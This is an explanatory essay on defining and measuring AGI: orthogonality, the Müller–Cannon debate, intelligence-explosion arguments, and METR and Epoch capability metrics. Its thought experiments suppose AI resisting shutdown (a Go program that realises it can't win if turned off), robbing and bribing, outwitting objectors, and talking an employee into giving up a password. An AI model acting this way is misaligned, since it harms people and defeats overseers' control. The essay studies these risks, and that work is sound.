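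A probe may find information that the model never uses. If it finds nothing, that is only weak reassurance, because researchers may have looked for the information in the wrong form, as happened with the first linear probe for Othello. A model that represents chemistry very well may also be a poor planner, so we can't judge how much harm it could do from its knowledge alone.

### Can it take up new research problems?

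An unsolved problem has no worked solutions to train a system on, so the system has to learn from its own attempts. The learning-based definition therefore fits best, especially where attempts are slow. If a biology laboratory can run 20 experiments a month, a system that needs 40 experiments will take two months, while one that needs 10,000 will take over 41 years. In a branch of mathematics where a computer can check each attempt, 10,000 attempts might take an afternoon, and efficiency would matter much less.

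Chollet's formula would mislead the laboratory in one respect. It divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, so if two systems both solve a problem after 40 experiments, the one that began with less relevant knowledge scores higher. The laboratory has no reason to prefer that system, and would probably be better off with one trained on more chemistry. It should compare systems by the number of experiments they need, without adjusting for prior knowledge.

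Learning tests also don't cover choosing what to research. Players of ARC-AGI-3 aren't told each game's goal, but a designer has already chosen it. A scientist often has to decide which question is worth asking, and may not find out for years whether she chose well.

### Which jobs can it do?

Employers already describe jobs in terms of what people can do, so a comparison with human abilities is the natural place to start, provided that it specifies which people. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe a test favoured by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, that avoids this choice by leaving the judgment to employers. An AI passes the "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The weighting makes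 a big difference. If a hospital employs 50 clerks on $40,000 and 10 surgeons on $300,000, an AI that could replace all the clerks but none of the surgeons would cover 83 per cent of the jobs but only 40 per cent of the wages.

Tests made for people can mislead an employer about a machine, because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who passes a law exam can nearly always remember yesterday's meeting and notice that a client is upset, but a machine that passes may not be able to do either. Fletcher and Khan add that benchmarks mostly consist of well-specified tasks, while people often show their intelligence when goals conflict and nobody has explained the rules. A short trial in the job would be better evidence than a profile of abilities, though it wouldn't show whether customers would accept a machine or the law would allow one.

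### Bostrom's sense of the word

In the best-known argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic, "intelligence" has a meaning close to the goal-based definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is finding ways to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is.

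Bostrom combines this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only as a means to something else. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. In Bostrom's examples, a highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

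Given his definition, the thesis is quite plausible. A program that can calculate the travel time of every route across a city can find either the fastest or the slowest. Changing its goal means changing one instruction, which doesn't affect its ability to compare routes.

"More or less" allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still be brilliant at arranging for his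 pains to fall on Tuesdays.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom says in a note that it doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist, both in theory, as with AIXI, and as physical machines. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for establishing this possibility and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely.

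According to the forum post *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the word "intelligence" in three ways: for the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks people can do, for a quantity on a single scale, and for skill at means-ends reasoning. An argument that switches between these senses may not support its conclusion.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

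Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that this is what happens. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

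They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater, and in premise 2 it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

Using one sense of "intelligence" throughout seems to make a premise doubtful. Premise 2 looks doubtful if the sense is general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a machine with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do so too. A purely instrumental system may be harmless. For example, a chess program searches for good moves but has no information about anything beyond the board, including the computer it runs on.

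A game-playing program would have to look beyond the game to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon imagine an improved version of the Go program AlphaGo that realises it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They compare the ordinary program to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and the improved one to a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a program that can consider robbing a bank would never consider whether winning at Go is worth the harm.

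Müller and Cannon accept that a very capable instrumental system could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly, and they don't conclude that AI is safe.

### The replies

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent program could evaluate whether winning at Go is the best goal to have, but it would need a standard for comparing goals. Its only standard is the number of games it expects to win, and by that standard giving up Go is nearly always a bad idea.

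An AI might change its final goal in special circumstances. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures one that wants paperclips, and offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ of them if the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the captive refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. The captive accepts because this leads to the most paperclips. Bostrom gives a more ordinary example, in which an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it.

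Leonard Dung also argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a superintelligence writing excellent papers on ethics. The thesis is only that the machine need not care about their conclusions. A skilled swindler may understand very well why his victims think he is wronging them, and use that understanding to choose his lies.

Some philosophers hold that moral knowledge motivates people. A superintelligence would behave morally if there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and nobody can know them without acting on them. Häggström concedes that his reply would then fail, but doubts that all three conditions hold. He adds that objective morality might not favour human survival.

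Dung thinks that even the strongest link between moral judgment and motivation would give little comfort. Philosophers who accept such a link say that a person who calls killing wrong but has no motivation to avoid it hasn't made a sincere moral judgment. The same would be true of a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everybody, but that wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

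Dung also has some evidence from existing systems. In reinforcement learning, developers can train similar networks to pursue very different rewards, including pointless ones. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this collects points. Dung leaves open whether every reward could produce the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence. The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that learning to notice what matters morally may be closely connected to learning to understand the world in general. If so, very capable systems might usually acquire both.

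The replies address the objection that the argument needs two senses of "intelligence". Achieving goals in a wide range of environments includes looking beyond the chessboard for ways to win and outwitting people who object. Being able to do these things doesn't provide a reason to abandon the goal.

They assume an agent that judges everything by one stable final goal. When somebody suggested to Häggström that the machine might see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, he answered that paperclips then couldn't have been its final goal. He later admitted that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that machines can have such goals. People often seem not to have a stable final goal. Whether future AI systems will have one depends on how developers build them, and no definition of intelligence can settle that. The argument therefore shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good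 goals, but not how likely bad ones are.

### An intelligence explosion needs a scale

Another argument about advanced AI depends on how much intelligence can grow. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. David Chalmers examined this argument in detail in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that a machine more intelligent than the people who built it should be able to design a better machine than any they can design, including itself, and that its successor can do the same. Chalmers concludes that if every machine does what it is capable of, we should expect a series of ever more intelligent machines.

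The series may still not produce machines much more intelligent than people. Suppose each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. After 50 generations, the latest machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the people who designed the first. But if the improvement starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, the total gain never passes 22 per cent. Chalmers's argument therefore depends on the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought that denying this thesis was the most promising way to resist the argument, but none of the commentators in a later symposium concentrated on it.

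Bostrom's 2014 book describes the process with a formula:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is a system's intelligence, $O$ is the effort and skill that go into improving it, and $R$ is its *recalcitrance*, or how hard it is to improve. If a system does all the work of improving itself, we can suppose that $O$ grows in proportion to $I$. The result then depends on $R$. With time measured in suitable units and a starting value of 1, the possibilities include these:

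| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Growth | $I$ at time 0.9 | $I$ at time 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | $dI/dt = 1$ | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| Stays the same | $dI/dt = I$ | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| Falls in proportion | $dI/dt = I^2$ | 10 | 100 |

In the last case, $I$ becomes infinite at time 1, which is physically impossible, so the formula would have to fail before then. Bostrom considered this case because of past progress in hardware and software. If intelligence doubles every 18 months under constant human effort, recalcitrance must be falling proportionally as intelligence rises.

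The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the growth rates that such arguments need. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he takes the hypothesis to be that artificial agents will improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate, causing a break in human history. According to *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, he objects to Bostrom's 18-month figure because the systems' intelligence did not double that often, even if computing power did. Fifty years of better hardware brought diminishing returns, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising. Diminishing returns are one of his five reasons for doubt, and they don't make an explosion impossible.

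Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, a player rated $d$ points above another has odds of about $10^{d/400}$ to 1 of winning, leaving draws aside. Suppose every doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a program's rating. The rating then rises steadily, gaining 600 points after ten doublings. But the program's odds of beating its original version accelerate, growing by 41 per cent with each doubling and reaching about 32 to 1 after ten.

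Unlike ratings and odds, "twice as intelligent" has no clear meaning until somebody chooses a scale, and some scales don't allow an explosion. Universal intelligence has a maximum, which AIXI reaches, so no agent's score could keep doubling. In *Can intelligence explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) therefore asks what an intelligence explosion could mean. Neither Bostrom's doubling nor Thorstad's diminishing returns can hold under every definition of intelligence.

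Chalmers avoids this problem by arguing that the process needs only an ability that helps a system improve that same ability, such as skill at designing AI, provided that it correlates with other abilities we care about. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) likewise says that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people. This is a better way to state the issue because researchers can measure how well a system designs AI and how well it does other things. They can also test whether doubling computing power improves either by much, and this part of Thorstad's challenge does not depend on the choice of scale. The shape of the curve would still matter a great deal to anyone hoping to intervene, because it determines how much time they would have.

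### Tracking capability without a definition

Some researchers measure what AI systems can do and leave the word "intelligence" alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures *time horizons*. It records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The usual way to estimate this is to fit a curve such as

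$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon and $b$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is four hours and $b$ is 0.6. The model then succeeds at 77 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 16-hour tasks. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, it needs tasks of about 48 minutes or less. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can hand the model four hours of work and rely on the result.

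METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction reduced some recent figures by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Researchers can use the index to compare models that never took the same tests. But its zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, so Astra's score being a third higher than GPT-4's does not mean it is a third more capable. A single number also hides the gaps in a model's abilities.

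In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replace "intelligence" with capability and power, where power is the ability to change one's environment. They want people to concentrate on preventing capable systems from gaining power. This distinction suits the question about stopping a system because it accounts for the system's access and money as well as its capabilities. Capability and power are not fully separate, though, since a system may be capable of talking an employee into giving it a password.

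It may also still be too early to insist on exact terms, or it may have been until recently. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to a region whose borders matter only when you approach it. MIRI makes a similar case with self-driving cars. From the 1930s on, people used the term without settling whether it covered a car that followed a buried cable, or one that crossed the United States in 1995 and steered itself for 98.2 per cent of the way. This doesn't seem to have held engineers back, though an exact definition would matter a lot to a court deciding who was responsible for a crash. By September 2026, prominent people were saying that AI had already crossed the border into AGI.

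### What is lost without a definition

More evidence about what systems can do may not end that dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called *essentially contested concepts*, terms from politics, art and morality that competent people keep disputing because applying them is partly praise or condemnation. For example, people who agree on all the facts of an election may still disagree about whether it was democratic. The paper claims only a partial fit, because Gallie also required the rival sides to recognise a shared example, and people arguing about AGI may not have one.

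One paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim holds only under definitions based on performance. It fails under definitions based on levels of capability, the structure of human abilities or learning efficiency, and there isn't enough evidence to decide it under economic definitions. The paper's author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so someone else should repeat the exercise before anyone relies on the results.

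Researchers can study how a particular system behaves without using the term "AGI", but people who have written it into a law or contract need to know when that condition has been met. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who decides whether a system meets it and who may change it. Fletcher and Khan cite Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which included the claim that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. They also warn that a contract with an AGI threshold may reward a company for delaying the announcement that it has reached AGI or for staying vague about what its models can do.

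Forecasts also need definitions, because a predicted date for "human-level AI" is not very informative without one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites survey results in which the median expert date is 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart, even though the two descriptions sound almost the same.

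Indexes and time horizons don't avoid the problem either, because somebody has to choose the tasks, just as Legg and Hutter have to choose how to weight environments. METR's horizons would probably look different if half the tasks involved calming frightened patients or settling disputes between neighbours. Epoch's index depends on which benchmarks exist, and developers tend to build benchmarks for abilities that are easy to score. A hospital that wants to know whether a model can run its pharmacy still has to decide which tasks matter there and test the model on them.
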